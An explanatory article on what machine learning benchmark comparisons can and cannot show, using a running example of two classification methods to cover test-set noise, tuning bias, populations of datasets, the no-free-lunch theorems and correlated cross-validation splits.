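# Statistical inference from machine learning experiments: generalising beyond a specific dataset and application

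## What does a machine learning experiment show, and what is claimed from it?

Statistical inference uses observed data to make a claim about something that has not been fully observed, and to estimate how wrong that claim could be. Machine learning is a family of techniques in which a computer derives a rule for making predictions from examples, instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. In machine learning experiments, the data are usually the scores of a few methods on a few datasets, and the claim is usually that one method is better than another. Most empirical papers in the field contain such a comparison, and researchers have argued for decades about how widely its conclusions apply.

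The usual format of the comparison dates from the 1980s. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, trace it partly to a speech recognition programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, whose manager Charles Wayne judged progress by scores on shared datasets. It also comes from a public collection of datasets that David Aha, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put online in 1987. With shared data, funders and rivals could compare systems on equal terms. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that scientists now also use the scores to support claims the format was not designed to support.

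### The parts of an experiment

A dataset for classification is a list of examples, each of which pairs an input, such as a photograph of a blood cell, with its correct answer, the label. Researchers split the list into a training set, from which the computer derives a rule for predicting labels, and a test set, which they hold back to check the rule on examples that played no role in making it. A metric turns the predictions on the test set into a number. The most common metric is accuracy, the share of test examples that the rule labels correctly. A benchmark is a fixed dataset, or set of datasets, together with a metric that researchers use to compare methods.

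A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher fixes before training, such as the learning rate, which governs how strongly each batch of examples changes the rule. Researchers tune hyperparameters by trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data, which should be a third portion of the dataset and never the test set. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers inside it) and the order of the training examples. The implementation is the particular code, libraries and default settings used to run a method.

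A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns training data into a model, and a trained model is the single predictor that one run of it produces. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explains the difference with two products. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains a classifier once and builds it into every instrument, so it needs to know how good that one classifier is. A company that sells an email program with a junk filter has to choose a learning algorithm, because the program will train a new filter on the messages that each user flags. The score of any single filter is only indirect evidence about how good the algorithm is. Most research papers are in the email company's position, because they study an algorithm but can measure only a handful of trained models.

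### A running example

Suppose a research team develops a classification method, A, and reports that it beats an established method, B, by 0.8 percentage points of accuracy on each of three datasets. Each dataset has a test set of 2,000 examples. The team trained both methods with five seeds per dataset and averaged the results. They ran everything in one codebase and spent more effort tuning A than tuning B. On one of the datasets, the average accuracies might be 90.8% for A and 90.0% for B, which correspond to 1,816 and 1,800 correct answers, a difference of 16 examples.

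Judging a lead of that size requires some statistical vocabulary. The population is all the cases a claim is about, and the sample is the part that someone has observed. Most formulas for inferring from a sample to a population assume that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same population by the same random process and no draw affects another. In Hardt and Recht's example, an i.i.d. sample of the American electorate would require repeatedly picking a person uniformly at random from the entire electorate. Real sampling falls short of this because some people cannot be reached or decline to answer, and populations change over time. Some populations, such as all spoken sentences of English, have no list to draw from.

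The estimand is the exact quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021), in *What Is Your Estimand?*, advise researchers to state it "in precise terms that exist outside of any statistical model". For a trained model the natural estimand is its expected error, the average over the whole population of examples, and its error on the test set is an estimate of that. The estimand for a learning algorithm involves more averaging. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, define it in a way that can be written as

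R(F, n) = E_D E_ξ [ r(F(D, ξ)) ]

Here F is the learning algorithm, D is a training set of n examples from the population, and ξ is the random choices that a seed fixes. F(D, ξ) is the trained model, and r is its expected error. The two E's are averages, one over all the training sets that the researchers might have drawn and one over all the random choices. To estimate these averages, the team in the example has five seeds but only one training set per dataset.

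Variance measures how much a quantity varies from one draw to the next. It is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, or how far the estimate would typically move if someone repeated the sampling. For an accuracy p on n independent examples, it is √(p(1−p)/n), so a model with 90% accuracy on 2,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.67 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that produces a range covering the true value in 95% of repeated samples. Here the interval runs from roughly 88.7% to 91.3%, or about 1.3 points either side of the estimate, which is more than A's lead of 0.8 points. This does not settle the comparison, because both methods were tested on the same 2,000 examples and an unusually hard test set lowers both scores.

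Readers can't interpret an error bar unless they know what varied. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) includes a conference checklist under which authors should name the factors behind their error bars, such as the train/test split or the starting weights, and state whether each bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. If the team in the example computes its bars from the five seeds, the bars show the variation among five training runs that shared a training set and a test set. These bars can be very short without any reduction in the uncertainty that comes from testing on 2,000 examples.

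### Five claims, in order of reach

A reader of the team's paper could take any of these claims from it:

1. The models that A produced gave more correct answers on these test sets than the models that B produced.
2. On data from the same distributions, with this code and this tuning, A as a learning algorithm yields more accurate models than B.
3. A stays ahead when other people tune and implement both methods.
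4. A is ahead on other datasets of the same kind.
5. Replacing B with A improves the outcome in a real application.

Papers seldom state which of these claims they intend. Woods (2018), in *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, observes that publishing a win on a benchmark implies both that the paper's innovation caused the difference and that it would also help on similar tasks. The first is roughly the claim about tuning and code, and the second is roughly the claim about other datasets. The scores alone don't establish either claim.

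A claim about **these models on these test sets** can be checked by counting correct answers. The labels have to be right and the code that computes accuracy has to work, but the claim doesn't involve probability. A's models got 16 more answers right on average, and results on other data can't change that.

**This algorithm on this data distribution.** The test examples and the training, which were fixed before, can now vary. For the test examples, Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions: the test data are independent of the models, they are an i.i.d. sample, and there are enough of them. Independence fails if the team looked at test scores while tuning A. In practice, the sample is often too small. A test set of 2,000 is large by common standards, since Eve and colleagues found that, among the most used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have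 fewer than 1,000 examples in total.

If the three conditions hold, they support a conclusion about the trained models, but not yet about the algorithm. Reimers and Gurevych (2018) showed how much this matters in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*. For each of seven language-labelling tasks, they trained 100,000 neural networks with the same code and configuration, changing only the random numbers. They then split the networks at random into two halves and treated the halves as rival methods. A significance test should declare a difference between identical methods in at most 5% of comparisons, but when they compared single networks from the two halves, it did so in 10.7% to 34.5% of cases, depending on the task. The test was working properly, since the two networks in a pair often did differ in accuracy, but it would be a mistake to attribute that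 difference to the method.

Averaging over five seeds, as the team did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time in five case studies. Redrawing the data caused the most variance, and redrawing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much. So by using five seeds, the team tested one of the smaller sources of variance, and they did not report how a different training set would have changed the result.

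**Other tuning and other code.** Tuning is a source of variation, because a second search with the same budget can end on different hyperparameters. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this caused on average about as much variance as the starting weights. In the running example, tuning is also a source of bias. Eve and colleagues count tuning as part of the learning algorithm, provided it uses only the training data. By that definition, the team has compared A with a large tuning budget against B with a small one, and the previous claim may be true of that pair. A reader who credits A's advantage to the idea behind it must also assume that B would not have caught up with equal tuning. More seeds and larger test sets do not remove this bias, since they only measure the same unequal comparison more precisely. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises reporting the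 tuning procedure and applying it to the older methods as well as the new one.

The single codebase raises a similar difficulty. Authors often leave small programming details out of their papers, and in *Are We Learning Yet?*, a review of 107 survey papers, Liao, Taori and colleagues conclude that two implementations of nominally the same algorithm can amount to different methods. One codebase gives only one observation of the implementation's effect, which is too few to estimate a variance. The reader therefore has to assume that the implementation matters little or look for evidence elsewhere.

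**Other datasets of the same kind.** The dataset itself could also have been different. In experimental design, a factor is fixed if the tested values are the only ones of interest, and random if they stand for a larger set. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, give the example of language models that must find a checkmate in one move. The number of worked examples in the prompt is a fixed factor, and the chess position is a random one because the conclusion is supposed to hold for positions that nobody tested. Whether a factor is fixed or random depends on the claim. If the team cares only about its three datasets, the dataset is a fixed factor and adds no uncertainty. If the team claims that A is better at classification in general, the dataset is a random factor, and the team has three observations of it. The 6,000 test examples make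 each of the three differences more precise, but they don't increase the number of datasets or measure how much the difference would change on a fourth.

It is also unclear what population of datasets the three are a sample of, as Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) stress in *Position*. This problem was absent or milder in the earlier steps, because test examples at least come from an identifiable source. Dietterich's ordered list of nine statistical questions about learning algorithms starts with the accuracy of one classifier when test data is plentiful, and ends with which algorithm will do better in new domains. Dietterich called this last question "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning".

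**A real application.** Liao and colleagues separate a learning problem, which is a dataset plus a metric, from a task, which is a goal that people describe in words, such as recognising pneumonia on X-rays. External validity is the extent to which a finding holds under conditions that were not tested, and they apply the term to the link between the learning problem and the task. A hospital that wants to replace B with A needs more than this link, because its patients may differ from those in the datasets, and accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm equally, while the hospital may consider one worse than the other. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that any step from performance to a decision must meet conditions that are not statistical properties of the test set. The decision rule has to reflect what the outcomes are worth, treat subgroups fairly, and have no harmful effects on the wider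 system.

The five claims are ordered from narrowest to broadest, but an applied user doesn't need to establish each one in turn. The blood cell company can collect a fresh sample of its own cells, have an expert label them, and test one model trained with A against one trained with B. That experiment is directly relevant to its product, even if A loses on every other dataset. Someone proposing a general method needs all five claims, because they don't know where readers will use it.

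### Why the steps are inductive

Except for the counting, all of this is inductive reasoning, which goes from examined cases to unexamined ones. True premises guarantee a true conclusion in a deductive argument, such as a mathematical proof, but not in an inductive one. A could win on three datasets, or on three hundred, and lose on the next one without contradiction. Herrmann and colleagues suspect that this is easy to overlook in a field where many researchers are used to formal proofs. They also regard most of the field's experiments as exploratory research, which generates hypotheses, although the papers present them as confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis fixed in advance.

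Freiesleben and Zezulka express the structure of such an argument as M ∧ A → I, meaning that the measurement M and the assumptions A (unrelated to method A) together imply the inference I. In this form the argument is logically valid, and all the doubt is about the assumptions, which a critic can examine. Broader inferences need more assumptions, and a single false one leaves the conclusion unsupported.

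The assumption at each step needs a different kind of support. For new test examples, the support can be random sampling, which also lets the team calculate the likely size of the error. For tuning, it can be a rerun in which both methods get the same budget. The three datasets were not drawn at random, so the assumption about new datasets needs other support, such as an explanation of why A works and evidence that the new data have the property A exploits. If the team offers neither, a reader who expects A to win on a fourth dataset is relying on its resemblance to the first three.

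## What population do a few datasets stand for?

Abstracts of papers on new classification methods often end with a claim such as "our method performed better than existing methods on real data sets". In *A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies* (2013; journal version 2015), Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues gave this claim a meaning that a statistical test could support. They treated the datasets in a study as a random sample from a larger population of datasets, but researchers rarely choose datasets in a way that fits this framework.

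### Datasets as random draws

The framework starts from a learning algorithm's expected error, written ε(n, M, P) for a method M, n training examples and a data distribution P. Within one dataset, n and P are fixed. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues mention a leukaemia dataset with 38 patients and a breast cancer dataset with 76. These have different distributions, so we can't infer a method's error on the breast cancer data from even a perfect estimate of its error on the leukaemia data, unless we have some reason to think the distributions are similar.

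For a claim about many datasets, both quantities have to vary. Let Φ be a random variable whose outcomes are distributions, and N a random variable whose outcomes are dataset sizes. Chance then enters twice whenever someone draws a dataset, first in the choice of a distribution and a size, and again in the choice of examples from that distribution. The null hypothesis, which is the statement that a test tries to reject, is that methods A and B have equal expected error over all these draws:

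E[ε(N, A, Φ)] = E[ε(N, B, Φ)]

The average is over datasets from an area of application, such as gene-expression data on cancer. A dataset's size can be related to its distribution, for instance if studies of rare diseases tend to be small.

An average of this kind can hide many reversals. In a demonstration on 50 gene-expression datasets, Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues compared a simple classifier using only 20 selected genes with the same classifier using all of them. The 20-gene version had an error rate 4.5 percentage points lower on average, but the standard deviation of the difference across datasets was 10 points. If the differences followed a bell curve, the version using all the genes would have had the lower error rate on about a third of the datasets.

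Part of that spread is noise, because each dataset gives only an estimate of the difference. Write Δ for the true difference on a dataset and Δ̂ for the estimate. The variance then splits into two terms:

Var(Δ̂) = Var(Δ) + E[Var(Δ̂ | Φ, N)]

Var(Δ) measures how much the true difference varies between datasets, and the other term is the average estimation noise within a dataset. Only more datasets can average out Var(Δ). Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues observe that many authors regard Var(Δ) as a nuisance and sometimes exclude datasets that behave differently from the rest. This is a serious mistake when the claim is about new datasets, because Var(Δ) determines how far the difference on a new dataset could be from the average.

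### Datasets as patients

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test a treatment on some patients and recommend it for others. *Towards evidence-based computational statistics* (Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier, 2017) compares datasets to patients, methods to therapies, and prediction error to the clinical outcome. Experiments on simulated data correspond to animal studies, in which the researcher controls the conditions but cannot be sure that the results carry over. Computer scientists have an advantage over medical researchers because they can run every method on the same dataset without damaging it, so each dataset gives a direct comparison of A and B.

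Inclusion criteria are probably the most useful thing to borrow from clinical trials. A trial might admit only adults without diabetes, so a doctor who reads the results knows which patients they concern. Boulesteix and Hapfelmeier (2016), in *Can and should the choice of statistical methods be more "evidence-based"?*, suggest doing the same for datasets. The researcher picks a repository, sets criteria in advance, such as having between 30 and 1,000 observations, and uses every dataset that meets them.

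The analogy is weaker for sampling. Sick people usually seek medical help, which lets researchers recruit from the population they care about. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier give three reasons why this is harder with datasets. Most fields have no register of datasets. Every way of finding them is selective, whether through a repository, a software package, the website of a published paper or a personal contact. And a dataset has no natural boundary, since anyone can split it, merge it with another or preprocess it differently. They conclude that benchmark results are conditional on the source of the data and are not proper inference about a population.

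Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues call it questionable whether researchers ever select datasets at random, but they assume random selection "for simplicity" in their 2013 framework. A researcher's favourite database might hold mostly small datasets, or many on one disease, and the average over the database would then differ from the average over the field.

### The objection from convenience

Other researchers have made this their main objection to the usual benchmark study. Hand (2006) states in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* that a collection of test datasets "will not be representative of real data sets in any formal sense". Herrmann and colleagues cite versions of the same point by Salzberg (1997) and by Aha (1992), the founder of the Irvine collection. They add that the theory of significance testing assumes random samples from a population of interest. Datasets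 usually enter a benchmark because somebody had them and could share them. If each dataset's chance of selection is unknown, a test across datasets can still produce a p-value, but the way the datasets were chosen doesn't justify its usual interpretation.

Hand also doubts that the average is worth knowing. A user has one problem, and a method that does badly on most kinds of data may be very good on that one. Random sampling would only give a better estimate of an average that the user does not want. A narrower population would help, because its average is closer to the user's case.

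Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) point out in *The worst of both worlds* that researchers rarely describe the population behind a benchmark in enough detail for anyone else to draw another sample from it, so new data cannot refute their claims. If A loses on a fourth dataset, its inventors can always reply that their claim did not cover data of that kind. This problem does not show that A will lose on new data, since results from convenient datasets may still carry over.

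### The same mistake in psychology

Psychologists have argued about this for half a century, using the terms fixed and random factors. A typical experiment on language might test whether people read one type of word faster than another, using 20 words of each type. Clark (1973), in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, criticised researchers who treated the participants as a sample of people but the words as the only words of interest, and then drew conclusions about language in general. If the 20 words of one type happened to be easy, new participants who read the same words would reproduce the difference, however many took part.

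*More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (Forster and Dickinson, 1976) simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, tests that treated either the words or the participants as fixed found an effect at least ten times as often as they should have. In a machine learning comparison, the datasets correspond to the words, and the test examples and seeds correspond to the participants.

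Yarkoni (2020), in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the criticism to most of experimental psychology and gives a practical test for telling the two kinds of factor apart. A factor is fixed if changing it would change the research question, and random if a replication could use other values and still count as a replication. A team that would accept a rerun on three other datasets as a replication is therefore treating the dataset as random. A simple model of its results would be

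d_jk = δ + u_j + e_jk

where d_jk is A's lead on dataset j in run k, δ is the average lead in the population, u_j is the amount by which dataset j departs from that average, and e_jk is noise. An analysis that leaves out u_j treats the datasets as fixed.

Yarkoni shows the effect of such an omission by simulating 20 experiments on the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink if the word names a different colour. Each experiment had 20 new participants, with 200 trials per person. Without a term for differences between people, the model gave intervals so narrow that each excluded most of the other experiments' estimates. Adding the term widened the intervals enough to correct this. Even with u_j, however, a model fitted to datasets chosen for convenience estimates the spread among convenient datasets, which may be smaller than the spread among all datasets.

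Yarkoni also distinguishes "fast" from "slow" generalisation. Researchers who generalise fast assume that a result holds in all similar-looking situations until someone finds an exception. Those who generalise slowly assume that it holds only in nearly identical situations until further experiments show that it holds more widely. Psychologists mostly generalise fast, and Yarkoni recommends that they do it slowly.

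In *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, a blog post on Yarkoni's article, the statistician Andrew Gelman agrees with almost all of this but argues that even slow generalisation can go further than the data justify. Someone who rolls a die ten times and gets three sixes has learned almost nothing about that die, let alone about dice in general. Similarly, A's lead of 0.8 points might be noise even on the datasets where the team observed it. Gelman would also drop the words "fixed" and "random", since economists use "fixed" in another sense. He would instead treat the whole experiment as one of many possible studies, each with its own effect. For benchmarks, both descriptions imply that the analysis should allow for variation between studies, even when only one study exists.

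### Three possible warrants

A warrant is a reason that justifies generalising from tested datasets to untested ones. There are at least three candidates, and they fail in different ways.

Random sampling from a listed population is the most secure basis for generalising from a few datasets. It requires a list of datasets, a rule for what counts as one dataset, and a random draw that the researchers do not revise after seeing the results. Probability theory then gives the likely size of the sampling error, without assuming anything about how similar the datasets are. If the researchers use every dataset on the list, there is no sampling error. However, the conclusion covers only the list. A random draw from OpenML supports a claim about OpenML, and a company whose data would never appear there needs an additional argument to apply that claim to its own data. Lists can also contain several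 versions of the same data, and a researcher who counts them separately will overestimate how much independent evidence there is.

A judgement that datasets are exchangeable can stand in for a random draw. Datasets are exchangeable with respect to A's lead if every ordering of the same set of leads is equally probable before anyone sees the results. Suppose this holds for the three tested datasets and a fourth, untested one. Each is then equally likely to show the smallest lead, so the chance that the fourth lead falls below all the others is at most 1/4. Predicting that A's measured lead on the fourth dataset will be at least as large as the smallest of the first three will therefore be right at least 75% of the time. This result needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution of leads.

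The judgement fails if the researchers know something that sets the tested datasets apart, and they often do. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues warn that inventors tend to adapt a new method to the example datasets used during its development, so it is likely to do much worse on others. Hand describes the same process across a whole field, where some methods do well on a standard collection purely by chance, and the problem gets worse as more people use the collection. Researchers can handle a known difference, such as size, by restricting the claim to datasets of similar size or by modelling A's lead as a function of size, although three datasets are too few for much modelling. Unknown differences are harder to handle because the three results would not reveal them.

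An argument from shared features doesn't require treating the datasets as a sample. Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues discuss the example of linear discriminant analysis, a classical classification method that estimates how all the predictors vary together. With 10,000 genes, it has to estimate about 50 million variances and covariances, far too many for a study of a hundred patients. The diagonal version assumes that all the covariances are zero and estimates only the 10,000 variances. It should therefore do well when there are many predictors, few examples and weak correlations, while the ordinary version should improve relative to it when correlations matter and the sample is large. If the diagonal version does better on data with the first set of features, that supports a prediction about any other dataset that shares them, wherever it comes from.

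This warrant needs a correct explanation of the win and evidence that both the tested and the new datasets have the relevant feature. The explanation is hard to establish from three datasets in one field, because they have so much in common that three wins fit many explanations equally well. Separating those explanations takes controlled experiments. The feature can also be hard to observe. In the gene-expression example, a hundred patients are too few to estimate the correlations reliably, so a researcher cannot directly check whether the assumption holds in the dataset at hand.

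Random sampling, exchangeability and shared features justify generalisation best when combined. An explanation of why one method outperforms another can help narrow the population to datasets that look exchangeable, and a random sample from that population then provides an error estimate. Most benchmark studies do not sample datasets randomly, so their wider claims depend on assuming exchangeability or shared features, and the studies usually leave this assumption unstated.

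### What the no-free-lunch theorems prove

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert published the best-known form of the no-free-lunch theorems in 1996. They are often summarised as the statement that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, which might seem to rule out any generalisation beyond the datasets tested.

In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain the idea with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, someone predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the experience of earlier days. There are eight possible histories. Any prediction rule makes no mistakes in exactly one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Every rule therefore has an average error of 1/2 over the eight histories, so predicting that tomorrow will be like today is no better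 than predicting the opposite.

The same counting works for classification. Suppose temperature, colour and smell define eight kinds of bowl, and a training set contains the correct labels of six. The other two can have four combinations of labels. Any classifier gets both right in one of these, one right in two, and neither right in one, which again gives an average error of 1/2. Wolpert's general theorem extends this to random labels and larger problems, provided error is measured only on inputs outside the training set.

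Taken at face value, the result undermines benchmarks. Wolpert applied it to cross-validation, which chooses the method with the best score on held-out data, and concluded that cross-validation has no more formal justification than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method with the worst score. Preferring A because it won on three datasets is similar.

The conclusion depends on averaging over every conceivable labelling with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, point out that this amounts to assuming that labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Under that assumption, no algorithm could learn anything, so they all tie. In the Boulesteix framework, the theorem fixes Φ as the uniform distribution over all labellings. Some other symmetrical distributions also produce a tie, but most populations of datasets that researchers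 care about have regularities that one method may exploit better than another.

Wolpert did not deny this. The 1996 paper explicitly makes no claim that algorithms are equivalent in practice. Wolpert's later *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors indexed by all possible target functions. Roughly, one vector describes the algorithm and the other describes how probable each target is, so performance depends on how well the two are aligned. Wolpert argued that pure reasoning cannot establish this alignment, so the burden of proof is on anyone who prefers one algorithm to another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert never justified the uniform distribution either, or even the assumption that learning problems have a probability distribution.

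That reply also bears on Φ. If researchers draw from a list, they set the probabilities themselves, so it is clear what the probabilities mean. It is much less clear what a distribution over "all classification problems" would mean, and any claim about all classification problems has the same difficulty.

A weaker theorem holds without the uniform distribution. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. No method is therefore best for every problem, but a method can still be better for a particular class of problems, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend standard algorithms on these grounds. Many of these algorithms also take a model as input, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user considers suitable for the problem. The justification for using them is that they do as well as possible relative to that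 model. A benchmark claim can similarly be limited to one population, if researchers specify which one.

### Two populations for the running example

Suppose that the team's three datasets are collections of labelled microscope photographs from a public repository, with about 10,000 photographs in each. The team could write either of these populations into its paper:

1. All datasets of labelled microscope photographs that were in the repository on 1 March 2026, with 5,000 to 20,000 photographs and two to ten classes, counting one version of each dataset and excluding any that the team used while developing A.
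2. All datasets of 5,000 to 20,000 photographs that hospital laboratories will collect over the next three years to train blood cell classifiers, using the microscopes and stains now in common use.

For the repository population, the estimand is A's accuracy minus B's, averaged over the listed datasets with equal weight, using the team's own code and tuning. The team or a sceptic can draw datasets at random from the list or run all of them. The three original datasets aren't a random draw, because the team picked them, and if the team used them to develop A, they aren't in the population. A fresh random draw would fix both problems. The result would still be of limited interest to a hospital, because its photographs may look quite different from those that researchers upload.

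The hospital population is closer to the one a laboratory manager cares about, but most of its datasets don't exist yet, so the team can't sample them and would have to argue from features they share with the three public datasets. If the team believes that A wins because it handles uneven staining better, it needs evidence that this is the reason, and that staining in ordinary laboratories is about as uneven as in the public datasets. The equal leads of 0.8 points suggest that A's advantage varies little, but only among datasets that are in the same repository and that the same team would choose.

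A could perform better in the repository and worse in the hospitals, or the reverse. The team has not sampled the repository and has no evidence about staining in hospitals, so it can hypothesise that its result holds for either population but cannot yet claim that it does.

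## How much of a difference on one dataset is chance?

A's lead on each tested dataset must be larger than chance would produce before it matters whether A would win on a fourth. Chance affects a score through the choice of test and training examples, the random seed and the tuning. The usual remedy is to average several runs, but this reduces only the variation from sources that change between runs.

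### Noise from the test set

One model trained with A gave 1,816 correct answers and one trained with B gave 1,800, with a standard error of about 0.67 percentage points on each accuracy. If the team had tested the models on two separate test sets of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.93 points, which is larger than A's lead.

The team used the same test set for both, which allows a more precise comparison. Examples that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the difference. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 6% of the examples, or 120 in total. A must then be right on 68 of these and B on 52. Write d for the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, δ for the difference in accuracy and n for the number of examples. The standard error of the difference is

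√((d − δ²) / n) = √((0.06 − 0.008²) / 2000) ≈ 0.55 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −0.3 to 1.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. If neither model were better, each of the 120 examples on which the models disagree would be equally likely to favour either one, and a split at least as uneven as 68 to 52 would occur about 17% of the time. With the same rate of disagreement, a lead of 0.8 points would reach the usual 5% threshold on a test set of about 3,600 examples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size, the team would need about 7,300 examples.

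The same calculation works for the team's figure, which is an average over five seeds. For each test example, the team takes the share of A's five models that were right and subtracts the share of B's five that were right. The standard error is the standard deviation of these 2,000 differences divided by √2000. It is usually smaller than the standard error for a single pair of models, because averaging reduces the effect of mistakes that only one run makes. But it still applies only to these ten models, all trained on the same training set.

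### Why repeated splits are not independent

A claim about the algorithm has to allow for results that differ with other training sets. Bouthillier and colleagues trace work on this problem to Dietterich's 1998 paper, which focused on variation from data sampling. Dietterich distinguishes comparing two trained models, for which standard tests exist if there is an independent test set, from comparing two algorithms on limited data, which is harder.

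The common approach to the harder problem is cross-validation. The researcher splits the dataset into K parts, called folds, trains on all but one and tests on the one left out, repeating this until every fold has been the test set. Dietterich proposed a test that repeats two-fold cross-validation five times. Hothorn, Leisch and colleagues (2005) point out in *The Design and Analysis of Benchmark Experiments* that scores from different folds are correlated, and that Dietterich and several later authors ignored this when they studied how their tests behave.

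To see how much correlation matters, suppose that k results each have variance σ² and that every pair has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum consists of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

Var(average) = [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

If the results are independent, ρ is zero and the variance of their average is σ²/k, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², because averaging reduces only the variation specific to each result, not the variation they share. The average of k correlated results is as precise as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. When ρ is 0.2, ten results are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and adding more results never raises that number above five.

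Repeated random splits of one dataset share examples, so their scores are correlated. In 2003, Nadeau and Bengio proposed approximating this correlation, ρ, by the fraction of the data in each test set, in a formula that Eve and colleagues restate. For ten splits that each hold out 10% of the data for testing, ρ is 0.1 and the variance of the average score is (0.1 + 0.09)σ² = 0.19σ², where σ² is the variance of a single score.

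A further adjustment is necessary because researchers don't know σ² and estimate it from the spread of the ten scores. The shared part moves all ten scores together, so it doesn't show up in their spread. The sample variance s² is therefore too small, with an average of (1 − ρ)σ², or 0.9σ². Expressed in terms of s², the variance of the average is

(0.19 / 0.9) s² = (1/10 + 1/9) s²

In general, the factor is 1/k plus the ratio of test examples to training examples. A researcher who treats the ten splits as independent uses only 1/10, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.45.

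The correction is larger for the team, whose datasets have about 10,000 photographs each, 2,000 of them for testing. Suppose the team draws ten such 80/20 splits of one dataset, and A's lead averages 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6 across splits. Treating the splits as independent gives a lead of 4.2 standard errors, which looks decisive. The corrected factor of 1/10 + 1/4 reduces this to 2.25, just short of the 2.26 that a t-test on ten results requires at the 5% level.

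### Why the correlation cannot be estimated from the same data

The Nadeau–Bengio value for ρ is an assumption. Estimating ρ from the scores would be better, but this cannot work in general. Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of K-fold cross-validation is unbiased (equal to the true variance on average over repeated samples) for every data distribution. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes this theorem as a central finding.

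The obstacle is easiest to see for formulas built from squares and products of the fold scores. Let each score have mean μ and variance σ², and let any two scores have covariance c. The quantity to estimate is σ²/K + (K − 1)c/K. A squared score has expectation σ² + μ², and the product of two different scores has expectation c + μ². To match the σ² and c terms, the formula must give the squares a total weight of 1/K and the products a total weight of (K − 1)/K. These weights add up to 1, so the result also contains the unknown μ², which would cancel only if they added up to 0. Adding multiples of the scores themselves doesn't help, because their expectation is μ, not μ². If the scores are high on every fold, the algorithm may be good or the dataset may happen to be easy, and scores from one dataset aren't enough to distinguish the two.

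Researchers therefore rely on approximations. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues note that most methods for computing confidence intervals for an algorithm's error are simple procedures adjusted by rules of thumb, and that few have been proved to cover the intended quantity, even in very large samples. They compared 13 such methods on 19 prediction problems to see how often each method's intervals contained the true error.

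Hothorn and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the quantity they estimate. They treat the available dataset as the whole population and draw new training sets from it by bootstrapping, which means picking examples at random with replacement until the new set is as large as the original. The examples that a draw leaves out serve as its test set. Given the dataset, the training sets are independent draws, so standard tests apply, at least approximately. However, the conclusion applies only to this dataset, not to the distribution it came from. The researcher also chooses the number of draws, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so they recommend checking separately whether the difference is large enough to matter.

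They also showed that a fixed test set can favour the wrong model by chance. In a simulation with 150 training examples, the true relationship was a straight line, so a linear model was better than one with an added quadratic term. A test at the 5% level wrongly favoured the quadratic model in 7.2% of trials when it used one fixed test set of 150 examples, and in 5.4% when it used the examples left out of each bootstrap draw. Redrawing the training set could not reveal when the fixed test set happened to suit the quadratic model.

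### How much repeated splitting helps

If the Nadeau–Bengio approximation were exact, the correlation for an 80/20 split would be 0.2, and repeated splitting could never reduce noise more than five independent test sets would. Eve and colleagues tested this limit in 2026. They used simulated data and two large public datasets, one of lymph node scans and one of Yelp reviews, and set aside enough examples to measure each model's true error closely. They then calculated the sample gain, which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to have as little test-set noise as the average over many splits.

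The approximation was almost exactly right for ridge regression, a stable linear method. Its gain was 4.1 after 20 splits, against a predicted 4.2, and 4.8 after 200. After 200 splits, the gain reached 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a method that draws random features at each fit. On the real datasets, the gain was as high as about 11 after only 20 splits.

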